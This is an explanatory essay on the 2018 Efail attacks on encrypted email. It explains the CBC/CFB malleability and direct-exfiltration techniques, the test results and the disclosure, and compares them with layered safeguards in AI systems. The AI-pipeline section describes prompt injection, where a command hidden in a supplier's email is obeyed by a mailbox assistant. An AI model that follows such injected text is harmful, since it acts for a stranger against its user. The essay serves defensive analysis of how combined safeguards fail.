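# Efail and what it shows about combining safety layers in AI systems

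## Encrypted email, AI safeguards and the question between them

Efail is a set of attacks on encrypted email that eight researchers made public in May 2018. The attacks could make ordinary email programs send out the decrypted text of messages encrypted with OpenPGP or S/MIME, the two standards in common use. An email program handles such a message in stages. It decrypts the message, sorts out its parts, puts them together and shows the result.

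Companies that offer AI models to the public build broadly similar systems. A request to an AI assistant passes through filters, a model trained to refuse some requests, checks on what the model may do, and a display. Efail gives a reason to ask whether combining components can also do damage, even though each added protection is usually expected to leave less room for harm. The comparison with AI is an inference, since the Efail research was about email.

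### End-to-end encryption

The original email protocols sent every message unencrypted, and anyone on the route could read or change it, as Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) recount in *SoK*, a survey of attempts to secure email. Providers later added link encryption, which scrambles a message while it travels from one mail server to the next. Each server on the way still holds the readable text, which providers want so that they can scan mail for spam and malware. An attacker between two servers can also strip out the command that starts the encryption, and the servers then send the mail without it. Clark and colleagues cite measurements in which such stripping left 20% of the mail arriving at Gmail from seven countries unencrypted.

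With end-to-end encryption, the sender's program encrypts the message and only the recipient's program can decrypt it. According to EFAIL, the researchers' own website, the message should stay secret even from someone who has full access to the email account. The normal reason to use this kind of encryption is therefore that an attacker might get a copy of the encrypted message.

Public-key encryption uses pairs of keys. Anyone can encrypt something with a person's public key, but only that person's private key can decrypt it. Wouters, Huigens and colleagues describe how this works for email in *OpenPGP*, the current text of the standard. The sender's program generates a random session key for each message and encrypts the message with it. It then encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends everything together. The recipient's program decrypts the session key with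 the private key, then uses the session key to decrypt the message. S/MIME uses the same two-step method.

A digital signature, which is separate from encryption, lets the recipient check who wrote a message and whether anyone has changed it since. The recipient of an encrypted but unsigned message can't be sure where it came from.

### Why there are two standards

The main dispute was over how a sender can know that a public key belongs to the person named on it, rather than over the mathematics of encryption. Both standards use certificates, which link a name to a key, but they differ on who should vouch for that link.

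In S/MIME an authority, commonly the user's own organisation, issues certificates. That suits employers, who often keep copies of their staff's private keys so that they can scan and archive the mail. In OpenPGP a user's program can make a certificate by itself, and acquaintances may then vouch for it, an arrangement called the web of trust. Clark and colleagues trace the split to the early 1990s and PEM, a forerunner with a strict central hierarchy. Industry moved on to S/MIME, while privacy advocates preferred PGP, the predecessor of OpenPGP, because it had no such hierarchy. Users still divide roughly the same way, with companies using S/MIME and journalists, activists and whistleblowers using OpenPGP.

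Hanno Böck called the split between OpenPGP and S/MIME a big mistake when he opened a mailing-list discussion titled *Can the OpenPGP vs. S/MIME situation be fixed?* (2016). Callas (2016), who co-wrote the OpenPGP standard, answered that there are two standards because "they address different views of the world, technical as well as political". Atkins (2016) was less even-handed, writing that OpenPGP can support a hierarchy as well as a web of trust, whereas the certificates behind S/MIME cannot support a web of trust.

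Callas also gave the example of a sender writing to both Alice, who has an OpenPGP key, and Bob, who has an S/MIME certificate. The sender has to prepare two copies of the message. An encrypted email ordinarily uses one standard or the other, so neither serves as a backup if the other fails.

Few people use OpenPGP or S/MIME, the two email encryption standards that Efail attacks. "27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later" (Stransky et al., 2022) reports that only 5.46% of users at one large university had ever used either standard, and that 0.06% of the emails studied were encrypted. Those who do encrypt are disproportionately people who could be harmed if others read their messages.

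### Message parts and outside servers

After an email program decrypts a message, it still has to display it. MIME is the format that lets one email hold several parts, such as plain text, a web-style version of the same text, and attachments. *Media Types* (Freed and Borenstein, 1996) specifies how. The message header names a boundary, a string of characters that must not occur inside any of the parts. A line containing that string comes before each part. The part starts with its own short header, which can give its type, followed by a blank line and the content. A part can contain other parts, so a message is structured as a tree.

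The format specifies where each part begins and ends, but gives much less detail on how neighbouring parts belong together. Freed and Borenstein note that the basic multipart type lacks any notion of "structured, related body parts" and leave that to later extensions. So the email program has to handle much of this. In *Guidance on End-to-End Email Security*, Gillmor, Melnikov and Hoeneisen describe the typical routine, in which the program walks through the tree, looks for text not marked as an attachment, and shows that as the message.

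Encrypted material is another branch of the tree, and it contains further branches that appear when the program decrypts it. Normally the encryption covers the whole body, but an encrypted branch can also appear beside unencrypted ones because of forwarding, confusion, well-meant tampering or malice.

Many emails use HTML, the language of web pages, which can refer to content outside the message. The most familiar example is the tracking pixel, which CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes in its recommendation *On Tracking Pixels in Emails* (2026). The pixel is a tiny image on a remote server. To show it, the email program has to request it from an address that the sender wrote into the message. That address usually contains a code for the individual recipient, so the sender learns from the request who opened the email and from what network address. Providers can prevent this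 by not loading images automatically.

Tracking pixels are usually used for marketing, but the same mechanism can send other information, because the address in the request is text and all of it goes to the outside server. An email program that loads remote images therefore also sends data out, while the user believes she is only reading. Gillmor and colleagues note that fetching outside content for an encrypted message breaks the confidentiality that its user expects.

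### One request through an AI deployment pipeline

The AI deployment pipeline is the chain of components between a user and an AI model's effects. Suppose a woman asks an assistant with access to her mailbox to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and add it to her calendar.

Her request first goes through an input filter, a separate program (often a smaller AI model) that checks for signs of forbidden purposes. The filter finds none and passes the request to the main model. Developers have trained this model to decline certain requests, but the refusal is a learned tendency, with no separate list of rules that someone could inspect. Nothing in this request triggers a refusal, so the model makes a call to fetch the supplier's email. Ordinary software outside the model checks the call against the tool permissions, which let this assistant read mail and write to the calendar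 but not send mail.

The model's input now contains the woman's request and the text of the email, which a stranger wrote. If the email contains a command, the model may follow it as though the woman had given it. This is called prompt injection, and it happens when a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. An input filter that checked only the woman's request would have missed the command, because the email arrived later and through a different channel.

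After the model writes its answer, an output filter checks it and either releases it or holds it back. Finally, the display turns the answer into formatted text with links and sometimes pictures. If the display automatically loads pictures from outside addresses, it makes the same kind of request as an email program that does so.

Some products also filter retrieved documents, some ask the user to approve each action, and a long task may repeat the loop of model and tools hundreds of times. Nearly all products, though, combine safety layers such as filters, whose purpose is to prevent harm, with other components such as the display, which lets people read the answer.

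Every safety layer also needs a rule for what happens when its check fails. A layer that fails closed withholds the result instead of passing it on with a warning. There are strong reasons against failing closed, since people want to read their mail and get their answers. The S/MIME specification by Schaad, Ramsdell and Turner (2019) recommends the old maxim that software should be liberal in what it receives and conservative in what it sends. Accepting malformed messages helps programs of different ages and makers exchange mail. It also conflicts with failing closed, because a program that tries to read malformed messages will sometimes process one that an attacker has altered.

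### Two meanings of "in series"

The safeguards in such a system are naturally described as being in series, and that phrase has two meanings, which lead to different expectations.

It can mean that several guards stand between a danger and the harm, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. This is defense in depth. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from an AI model has to get past the input filter, the trained refusal and the output filter. Each could do its job if the others were absent. (Reliability engineers, confusingly, draw this arrangement in parallel, because one working guard is enough.)

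It can also mean that each component processes the previous one's output. In an email program, the decryption code passes text to the code that assembles the message's parts, which passes a page to the display, which sends out requests for pictures. Nobody designed these stages to catch one another's mistakes. The chain's safety depends on the assumptions built into each stage about the material it receives.

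Gillmor and colleagues describe a case in which passing a message between programs causes the problem. A developer may be tempted to put decryption in a separate program between the mail server and an ordinary email program. The email program then receives plain text with no sign of which parts arrived encrypted or who signed them, so it cannot show the user this information. The decrypting program can attach a label that supplies it, but an attacker can write the same label into a message beforehand. Unless the decrypting program removes the forged label, the email program will display a false assurance.

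An AI deployment pipeline is usually both a set of safeguards and a series of stages that pass text to one another. The output filter, for example, guards against harmful answers, but it also receives text from the model and passes text to the display. An engineer who counts the safeguards may conclude that the system is well protected and never check how text passes between the stages.

### Shared weakness and new failure path

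A shared weakness is a condition under which several safety layers fail together. For example, an alarm, a camera and a floodlight each give a house decent protection against burglars, but if all three are on one electrical circuit, a single blown fuse disables them all.

A new failure path is a way to cause harm that exists only because particular components were joined. For example, a front door might have a latch that turns by hand from the inside, so people can get out quickly in a fire, and a letterbox just below it. A burglar can reach through the letterbox and turn the latch. He couldn't get in this way if the door had no letterbox, or if it needed a key to open from the inside.

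The two problems differ in what happens when a component is removed. Removing the camera from the first house leaves the alarm as exposed to the fuse as before, while closing up the letterbox removes the burglar's route. With a shared weakness, an extra layer adds less safety than its owner hoped for, perhaps none. A new failure path is worse, because adding a component can make the house easier to enter than it was.

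Email has examples of both, even within one set of safeguards. SPF, DKIM and DMARC check whether a message really comes from the domain in its sender's address. SPF lists the machines that may send mail for the domain, DKIM adds a signature from the domain's server, and DMARC ties those results to the address the reader sees. They share a weakness because all three rely on settings published in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, so an attacker who can falsify directory entries threatens all of them.

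Combining the three checks creates problems of its own. Clark and colleagues cite Chen and others (2020), who identified 18 ways to attack the combination and found that every mail provider and email program they tested was vulnerable to at least one. Clark and colleagues blame a patchwork of protocols that different people designed at different times for different purposes. We can't tell from the number alone how many of the 18 attacks arise purely from combining the checks and how many from careless programming in one place.

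Mailing lists provide a simpler example. Some add a footer to each message they pass on. If the original message is signed, the signature covers the author's text but not the footer. Some email programs show the two as one continuous text, so the reader thinks the author signed the footer too, and whoever writes the footer can make the author appear to say things they didn't. This happens even though the signature is valid and the list is working normally. Gillmor and colleagues advise against sending messages with this structure.

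Even in a clear case, people can disagree about blame. One could argue that the email program should have kept the footer separate, and much of the dispute over Efail is similarly about whether a single component was at fault. The question is whether Efail shows that safety mechanisms placed one after another can create failures that none of them has alone, and whether this also applies to the filters, refusals, permissions and displays around an AI model.

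One view is that the combination was at fault, because the leak needed decryption, message assembly and web-style display to work together. Another blames the parts themselves, since the old encryption methods and carelessly designed email programs needed repair whatever they were combined with. A third is that layers help on balance, though less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, and that the danger to watch for is a shared weakness that lets one attack through all of them.

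## What Efail did and did not do

People still disagree about who was to blame for Efail, but they agree on nearly all of the facts. Most of those facts come from the team that found the attacks, led by Sebastian Schinzel, a professor of computer security at Münster University of Applied Sciences. Their conference paper, *Efail* by Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues (2018), describes two attacks. The altered-ciphertext attack changes the encrypted message itself, while direct exfiltration leaves it unchanged and surrounds it with other material.

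The two attacks are easy to confuse because both end with the victim's email program sending the decrypted text to the attacker's server, but they rely on different mistakes. *Mitigation of Attacks on Email End-to-End Encryption* (Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2020), written in part by members of the Efail team, lists them as separate classes, one exploiting weak encryption methods and the other exploiting the flexibility of MIME.

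### What the attacker starts with

Both attacks require an attacker to have a copy of an encrypted email that she can't read. The draft version of *Efail*, by Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, lists several ways to get one, such as listening in on the network or breaking into a mail server or the victim's account. She can keep the copy for years before using it. This is a demanding requirement, but end-to-end encryption exists to protect email from attackers who meet it, so it doesn't excuse the failure.

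She then builds a new email around the old encrypted text and sends it to any of the original recipients. She can also send it to the original sender, because email programs normally encrypt the session key for the sender as well. A careful user's message can therefore leak through a less careful correspondent's program. The new email can have a different subject and sender, and the attacker can hide the old material. When the victim opens the email, his program decrypts the text and, while displaying the result, sends the text to the attacker's server in a network request.

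In an Efail attack, the victim's own email program decrypts the message, and the attacker never gets the private key. *Preventing EFail Attacks with Client-Side WebAssembly* (2023), a paper about Swiss Post's secure email service, describes the adversaries as decrypting the messages, which is common shorthand. According to the Efail team's website, victims didn't need to replace their keys, and the attacks can't recover a message for someone who has lost the private key.

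SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which check the sender's domain, don't stop the new email either. The attacker can send it from her own domain, so it passes all three.

### Changing text without reading it

The altered-ciphertext attack depends on malleability. S/MIME encrypted messages with a method called cipher block chaining, or CBC. The sender's program cuts the message into blocks, each 16 bytes long if it uses the common cipher AES, and scrambles them with the session key. It also mixes each block with the one before it. To undo this, the recipient's program computes

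Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

Here Pᵢ is a block of readable text, Cᵢ is the matching block of ciphertext, Cᵢ₋₁ is the ciphertext block before it, and D is the cipher's decryption step, which needs the session key. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. XORing a string with the same value twice restores the original string.

The trouble is that Cᵢ₋₁ enters the formula directly, and the attacker has it in her hands. Suppose she knows that one byte of the message is the letter A, which computers store as 0x41, or 01000001 in bits. She takes the byte at the same position in the preceding ciphertext block and XORs it with 0x03, or 00000011. For that byte, the recipient's program now computes

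D(Cᵢ) ⊕ (Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ 0x03) = 0x41 ⊕ 0x03 = 0x42

and 0x42 is the letter B. She has changed the letter without the key and without knowing what D(Cᵢ) is. All she needed was a correct guess at the original letter.

The same arithmetic works for a whole block. If the attacker knows that a block's text is P and wants it to decrypt to Q, she replaces Cᵢ₋₁ with Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ P ⊕ Q. The two copies of P cancel, leaving Q. Poddebniak and colleagues call a pair of neighbouring blocks that she can use this way a malleability gadget. She can copy the pair repeatedly with a different Q each time, so one known block lets her write text of any length.

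The preceding ciphertext block, which the attacker has changed, now decrypts to 16 random bytes. Her text therefore comes out in pieces with junk between them, and she has to arrange it so that the display skips the junk. The first block of a message is an exception. It has no ciphertext block before it, so CBC mixes it with a starting value that travels with the message and that nobody decrypts. Changing that value alters the first block without creating junk. Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues (2018) show this in *EFAIL*, the slides for their conference talk, by changing the opening "Content-type" of a message to "Zontent-type" and leaving everything else intact.

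OpenPGP used a related method called cipher feedback, or CFB. Its last step is also an XOR with a neighbouring ciphertext block, so the attacker can make the same kind of change, but the junk appears after her chosen block instead of before it.

Guessing a block is usually easy because email programs begin messages with standard header lines that depend only on which program the sender used. A signed and encrypted S/MIME message typically opens with the same words, which fill more than one AES block. An attacker who has guessed a block can insert a reference to a picture on her own server, placed so that the secret text after it becomes part of the picture's address. When the victim's email program requests the picture, it sends her the text.

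Larger cipher blocks helped the attacker in Efail, though they are normally an advantage in a cipher. Poddebniak and colleagues found 3DES, an older cipher with 8-byte blocks, harder to exploit than AES, which has larger blocks. With 3DES, an attacker had only 8 bytes of chosen text between stretches of junk, which left little room to write a working image reference.

Cryptographers had long known about malleability and had used it against other internet protocols and even encrypted email. According to *Re* (2019), a later paper on email attacks, Katz, Schneier and Jallad presented an attack on both standards in 2000. Their attack worked only if the victim replied to a garbled message and quoted the garbage back. This serious limit helps explain why email kept the old encryption methods after other protocols had suffered from them. An attacker can send a web server thousands of altered messages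 and learn from each response, but an email normally gets no automatic response. In the summary of another talk, *Efail* (2018), the team traced people's confidence in encrypted email to the assumption that attackers would get no such response, and called that assumption wrong. The request for a remote picture gave the attacker the one response she needed.

### Integrity checks in S/MIME and OpenPGP

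Authenticated encryption is designed to catch this kind of tampering. The sender's program uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the ciphertext and sends the tag along with it. The recipient's program repeats the computation and compares the two tags. In the example above, the attacker XORed one ciphertext byte with 0x03, so the tags would no longer match, and she couldn't compute a new tag without the key. A program that fails closed would then show the recipient an error instead of the B.

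The integrity check helps only if the program waits for the result. OpenPGP software can decrypt a large message as a stream, passing on pieces of text as it goes and reporting any error at the end. Poddebniak and colleagues warn that a program that displays those pieces immediately could leak them, even with authenticated encryption.

S/MIME messages contained the encrypted session keys, the name of the cipher and the ciphertext, but no integrity check to show whether anyone had altered them. Many S/MIME messages have a digital signature, but this does not prevent the attack, because signatures are optional and an attacker can remove one. Email programs also commonly display messages whose signatures are invalid, partly because mail servers can break a valid signature by changing the line endings. By the time a user notices that something is wrong, the program has already requested the picture.

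OpenPGP did have a check, the modification detection code (MDC). In *Efail or OpenPGP is safer than S/MIME*, Koch (2018), a developer of the widely used OpenPGP program GnuPG, dates it to a meeting in March 2000. He and two others wanted to make the encryption more robust without forcing people to sign their messages. The sender's program uses a hash function, SHA-1, to compute a 20-byte fingerprint of the message, then encrypts the message and fingerprint together. After decryption, the recipient's program computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the one the sender included. An attacker who changes a message she can't fully read has no practical way to work out the new fingerprint.

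She can still send the altered message with the wrong code, cut the code off, or relabel the message as an older type that never had a code, which is possible because the label isn't encrypted. This last trick, a downgrade attack, had been public since 2002. Whether any of these works depends on how the recipient's software responds. The OpenPGP standard of the time required software to treat a failed check as "a security problem" but didn't specify what that meant in practice. Some programs dropped the message, while others showed a warning and then displayed the text anyway, which triggered the picture request. One program that did this was Enigmail, which connected GnuPG to the email program Thunderbird. The researchers and the GnuPG team argued over whether Enigmail or GnuPG was at fault.

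Compression was a second obstacle, though it wasn't intended as a security measure. OpenPGP programs normally compress a message before encrypting it, which turns the predictable header lines into bytes that vary between messages. The shortest version of the attack needed 11 known bytes at the start. Four were always the same, and the attacker had to guess the other seven.

To measure how hard the guessing would be, the team generated 100,000 imitation Facebook password-reset emails, encrypted them with GnuPG, and found only 211 different beginnings. The most common one covered 31% of the messages. They also encrypted about 500,000 real emails from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. These varied far more, but the 500 most common beginnings still covered about 41%. In popular programs, one email can contain up to 500 parts, each with its own guess, so Poddebniak and colleagues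 expected a single email to succeed in about 40% of cases. EFAIL gives a lower figure of roughly one success in three attempts. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for encrypted mail in general, since people who encrypt may write quite different emails from Enron's staff.

Compression made the attack harder to start but more precise once started. Compressed data can contain instructions to copy an earlier stretch of text, and the attacker can use these to assemble her own pieces and leave out the junk.

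### Direct exfiltration

In direct exfiltration, the attacker writes an email with three parts, which takes no arithmetic or guessing. The first part is HTML that begins a reference to a remote image but leaves the image's address unfinished. The second is the stolen encrypted message, unchanged, and the third finishes the address.

A vulnerable email program decrypts the middle part, joins all three parts into one page and passes the page to its display. The display has no record of where one part ended and the next began, so it treats everything between the start and the end of the address, including the decrypted message, as the address. When it requests the picture, it sends the decrypted message out as part of that address.

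Authenticated encryption doesn't prevent this attack. The attacker hasn't changed the ciphertext, so the integrity check correctly passes. The leak happens after decryption, when the recipient's program combines the genuine text with material from the attacker. The MDC doesn't prevent the attack either, as contributors to Openwall (2018), a mailing list for security developers, agreed the day after the attacks became public. Hanno Böck, whom the team thanked in the draft for his comments on the attack, wrote in a blog post titled *Efail* (2018) that the easiest Efail attack "doesn't need any weak cryptography at all".

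The attack therefore does not depend on the encryption standard. It worked on both OpenPGP and S/MIME messages, and it would have worked on messages encrypted with a better method. The attacker could also put several stolen messages in one email and collect the decrypted text of all of them at once.

Poddebniak and colleagues attribute direct exfiltration to faulty isolation between secure and insecure parts of a message. Thunderbird had this fault from version 0.1, released in 2003, so a simple attack on a popular program went unnoticed for fifteen years. One likely reason is that programmers had no written guidance on how to handle the case. The MIME format specifies little about how neighbouring parts belong together, and according to the slide on direct exfiltration in a later lecture, *Efail attack and its implications* by Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, the encryption standards don't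 define it either.

### What the tests found

The team examined 48 email programs, including desktop programs, phone apps and webmail services. They first looked for backchannels, which are functions that make a program contact an outside server. By default, 13 programs loaded remote pictures. The rest blocked pictures or asked the user first, but the researchers found web-style content that got around the blocking in 22 programs. Some programs contacted outside servers for other reasons, such as checking whether a sender's certificate was still valid. By the conference talk in August 2018, the team had counted 40 programs out of 47 with a backchannel that required the user only to open the email.

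With a backchannel alone, a stranger learns only that someone has opened an email. To test whether it could also carry decrypted text, the team needed working encryption. In 13 of the 48 programs, they found no support for encryption or couldn't get it working, which left 35. The published abstract of *Efail* reports that text could leak from 23 of 35 programs tested with S/MIME and from 10 of 28 tested with OpenPGP.

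The S/MIME figure is reported as both 23 and 25 of 35. The team gives 25 on EFAIL, as do the summary of their August talk at the Black Hat security conference and the Horst Görtz Institute's university press release, *Email encryption standards hacked*. The confusion may come from the paper's draft. Its text counts 17 programs that leaked with no action from the user and eight that needed some action or a better-placed attacker, which makes 25, but the same passage gives the total as 23. The draft's program-by-program results also add up to 23, and the final abstract gives the same total, so 23 is the better number.

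The denominator matters more than this discrepancy. The 35 are all the programs in which the team got either standard working, but the draft's results mark ten of them as having no S/MIME support. Of the 25 programs that could have leaked an S/MIME message, 23 did. The exceptions were Claws and Mutt, both on Linux. The problem therefore affected nearly every program that supported S/MIME, rather than the roughly two thirds that "23 of 35" suggests.

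The OpenPGP results were much better, and the MDC was a large part of the reason. Of the ten programs that leaked, nine leaked when the code didn't match, five when it was missing, and six when the attacker had relabelled the message as the older type. Most of the programs that didn't leak refused to display the altered text. The comparison between the standards is imperfect because compression also protected OpenPGP and the programs tested for each standard only partly overlap. Still, it is reasonable evidence that an integrity check works when software acts on the result.

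In the draft's tests of direct exfiltration, 17 of the 48 programs failed to keep the parts of a message separate. Most of these 17 would leak only if a company's mail gateway had decrypted the message before the program received it. The attack worked directly in five programs: Apple Mail on the Mac, Apple's Mail app on the iPhone, Thunderbird, Postbox and MailMate. The two Apple programs loaded remote pictures by default, so opening the email was enough. The other three needed the user to do something, though in Thunderbird and Postbox a single click anywhere in the message could trigger the leak.

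The five programs out of 48 included Apple Mail and Thunderbird, which were widely used, so the count of programs doesn't measure how many people were exposed. The tests show that the channels existed in the versions the team tried, but not that anyone had used them against real victims. That would be hard to establish now, because an attacker who controlled the mail server could have deleted the attack emails after the victims opened them.

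### From the first report to publication

The team contacted developers long before the public disclosure. According to *a unified timeline*, a compilation of public statements about the disclosure, they wrote to the makers of Thunderbird on 25 October 2017 and to Google on 3 November. They reported the altered-ciphertext attack to Enigmail on 23 November and to GnuPG a day later. Koch answered within hours that the MDC should stop the attack. In December the researchers informed Germany's computer emergency response team and its federal office for information security, which passed the report on to other companies.

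These early reports concerned altered ciphertext. According to the timeline, the team told Thunderbird, Apple and other makers about direct exfiltration only on 10 February 2018. The makers of the most exposed programs therefore had about three months to deal with this easier attack. Thunderbird had more than six months to deal with the harder one, altered ciphertext. The team first proposed to publish in April, then moved the date to May.

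Late on 13 May, Schinzel announced on Twitter that the team would publish critical vulnerabilities in both standards on 15 May. The security mailing list BreachExchange carried his advice that people with very sensitive messages should temporarily disable encryption in their email programs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, published similar advice the same day. Only a small group had the details, so other people argued about the announcement without them.

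The details leaked on 14 May, and the team released the paper early. Tech Monitor reported that the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had published first. The University of Fribourg, whose researchers studied the episode as a case of how security flaws become public, describes a chaotic situation in which how the flaws were disclosed became a controversy of its own. Schinzel later said that he would probably not announce a flaw before releasing the details again, and that he would keep to the usual 90-day deadline because giving developers more than 200 days had not helped. In the later lecture, the team's assessment of the disclosure included "Embargo broken" and "Community angry".

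Some of the confusion about what Efail broke probably dates from those two days. "Vulnerabilities in PGP and S/MIME" could mean that the ciphers, the standards or some email programs had failed, and each reading is partly true. By the evening of 14 May, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, had published a more careful notice, *OpenPGP and S/MIME mail client vulnerabilities* (2018). It describes altered ciphertext under one catalogue number for OpenPGP and another for S/MIME. It describes direct exfiltration separately, as a fault in programs that don't isolate the parts of a message.

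### The components that were joined

The Efail researchers attacked OpenPGP and S/MIME separately, and did not use either standard to expose messages encrypted with the other. An S/MIME message leaked in the same way whether or not the victim had OpenPGP installed. The two names appear together in headlines because the researchers tested both standards and found weaknesses in both. It would therefore be wrong to cite Efail as a case of two layers of encryption weakening each other, since neither standard was layered on top of the other.

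The joining happened inside the email program, between decryption and the other steps needed to show a message on the screen.

| Component | In the altered-ciphertext attack | In direct exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption method | Allowed predictable changes to the text | Worked as designed |
| Integrity check | Missing in S/MIME; in OpenPGP, some programs carried on after it failed | Had nothing to detect |
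| Message assembly | Played little part | Put the attacker's parts and the decrypted text on one page |
| Web-style display | Treated altered text as a reference to a remote picture | Treated the joined text as a reference to a remote picture |
| Network request | Carried the text to the attacker's server | Carried the text to the attacker's server |

Of these components, only encryption and the integrity check are safety layers, so the vulnerable programs mostly combined a safety mechanism with ordinary features rather than with another safety mechanism.

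One small result in the draft comes closer to showing two safety mechanisms interfering with each other. Many email programs block remote pictures to protect the reader's privacy, which is a safety layer too. In three of these programs, Poddebniak and colleagues could get past the blocking by encrypting the email that contained the picture reference, so encrypted emails got less protection from remote pictures than unencrypted ones. The cause may have been an ordinary programming mistake, with developers applying the blocking to normal messages but forgetting decrypted ones.

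## The view that the combination was at fault

On the day the details of Efail came out, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier blamed the combination. In *Details on a New PGP Vulnerability*, Schneier (2018) wrote that the vulnerability was not in PGP or S/MIME but "in the way they interact with modern e-mail programs". His evidence was that users had two stopgaps: they could stop decrypting mail inside the email program, or they could turn off its web-style display. Neither step changes the encryption, but either one closes the usual route by which the decrypted text leaks.

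The fact that a leak needed the display doesn't prove that everything else was sound. An integrity check that programs enforced would also have stopped the altered-ciphertext attack, so the same reasoning could be used to blame the encryption. Schneier's argument is much better for direct exfiltration, which a stronger cipher would not have stopped.

He developed the idea three weeks later in *E-Mail Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, writing that there was "nothing wrong with PGP or S/MIME in and of themselves". He expected more flaws of this kind as more devices went online, some of them caused by the way two secure systems interact. In one example, Gmail ignores dots in an address, but Netflix treated two addresses that differed by a dot as two customers, so a stranger's bill could arrive in someone else's inbox. Schneier didn't know whom to blame for this problem.

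The same essay also calls Efail a vulnerability "in a standard", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing was wrong with the standards. For S/MIME, which had no integrity check, it is more accurate to say the standard was vulnerable. Andy Sherman, a reader of Schneier's blog, suggested that MIME was at fault instead, because it could have forbidden a quoted string to run from one message part into the next. But that rule would have made MIME responsible for the grammar of HTML, a separate standard written by different people.

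### When one machine decrypts and another displays

Many companies decrypt incoming mail at a gateway, a machine that handles mail for the whole company, rather than on employees' computers. The gateway passes the messages on as readable text, so staff don't have to install anything or look after keys.

Poddebniak and colleagues explain why this makes direct exfiltration harder to prevent. An email program that decrypts messages itself could keep the secret text apart from the rest of the message, much as a web browser stops one site from reading another's data. A program behind a gateway can't do this, because it no longer has a way to identify which part was secret. The gateway has no information about which email programs the staff use or how those programs will put the parts together.

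Poddebniak and colleagues tested two gateways. Others were hard to obtain, and each can be configured in many ways. The first gateway, as configured, allowed a direct exfiltration attack. The second showed only the first part of a message and turned the rest into attachments. They found no direct attack on it in the limited time they had, and they recommend its method to other gateway makers.

Most of the email programs that mixed message parts leaked only when used with a gateway, so the same program could be safe at one company and leak at another. This is about as clear an example as Efail offers of a failure caused by a combination of components. But the sample included only two gateways, and the researchers called the first one's configuration insecure, which puts some of the fault on a single component.

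After Efail became public, Martijn Brinkers of CipherMail, which makes an email gateway, concluded that the gateway was not directly vulnerable because it only decrypts, checks and forwards mail and never loads remote content. Eight years later, after a report from researchers at ETH Zurich, CipherMail (2026) announced fixes for five flaws, three of which could expose message text. The company still held that decrypting a message discloses nothing by itself, and that most such leaks happen when another component acts on the result.

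One such component is a link scanner, a security product that opens the web addresses in incoming mail to check whether they are dangerous. If an attacker has put decrypted text into an address, the scanner sends that text out when it opens the address. The gateway and the scanner are both meant to protect the user, and the leak requires both. This is closer to safety mechanisms defeating each other than the 2018 attacks were, since most of those combined decryption with an ordinary display. CipherMail describes this attack but does not report that anyone has used it against real victims.

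Another leak can happen without anyone displaying the message. A mail server that can't deliver a message normally sends a notice back to the sender, often quoting the message. If the gateway has already decrypted the message and the sender is an attacker, a notice that quotes it gives her the decrypted text. The server may belong to another organisation, so the gateway's owner can't just turn the notices off. CipherMail's main fix replaces the return address on encrypted mail with an internal one. The company calls the problem inherent to encryption gateways in general. It has an interest in saying so, but its reasoning applies to any gateway that decrypts mail and forwards it with the original return address.

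### Accidents in which nothing broke

The idea that a combination can be at fault is much older than Efail. Its best-known statement comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Investigators had largely blamed the plant's operators. Perrow's summary was "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). The industry responded with better training and equipment. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow called these steps useful but minor.

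His book *Normal Accidents* turns this into a theory with two conditions. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event follows another with too little slack for anyone to step in. Perrow thought that when both are present, small faults will eventually combine into a serious accident. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

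An email program arguably meets both conditions. The people who wrote the display code had no particular reason to think about decryption, and the program sends the request for a picture before the reader notices anything odd.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, goes further and thinks an accident can start without even a small fault. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, they produced brief false signals, which engineers knew to be normal. The software registered the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft fell to the surface. The legs, the software and the engines had all worked as specified, but the designers hadn't considered how the signals from the legs would affect the software.

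Leveson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of a system and can't be determined by examining its components one at a time. In a later paper, *Safety-III*, Leveson uses the example of a gun to distinguish safety from reliability. Firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is both reliable and safe. In a crowded shopping mall the gun is just as reliable, but firing it is unsafe. In direct exfiltration, the decryption code was reliable in this sense because it produced the right text every time. The danger depended on where the text went next.

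She also rejects the search for a single root cause. One of her group's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, and each decision could look correct to the person making it. Encrypted email similarly relies on standards that separate groups set for encrypting a message, dividing it into parts and displaying a web page.

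### Safeguards that add danger

Perrow also argued that safety devices can make matters worse, since each added device can interact with the rest of the system. The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit is an example. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, its builders installed cone-shaped guides for the coolant to make the plant safer. In 1966 a piece of the guides' metal liner broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Workers later decided that the guides served no useful safety purpose and removed them, and the reactor eventually restarted without them.

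The Fermi 1 accident partly supports Perrow, since the path to the meltdown existed only because someone had added a safety device. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues that the designers could have avoided the accident by asking what would happen if the liner came loose. If that is right, the accident was hardly inevitable, which counts against Perrow. It is also a less pure example of interaction than the Mars lander, because something broke.

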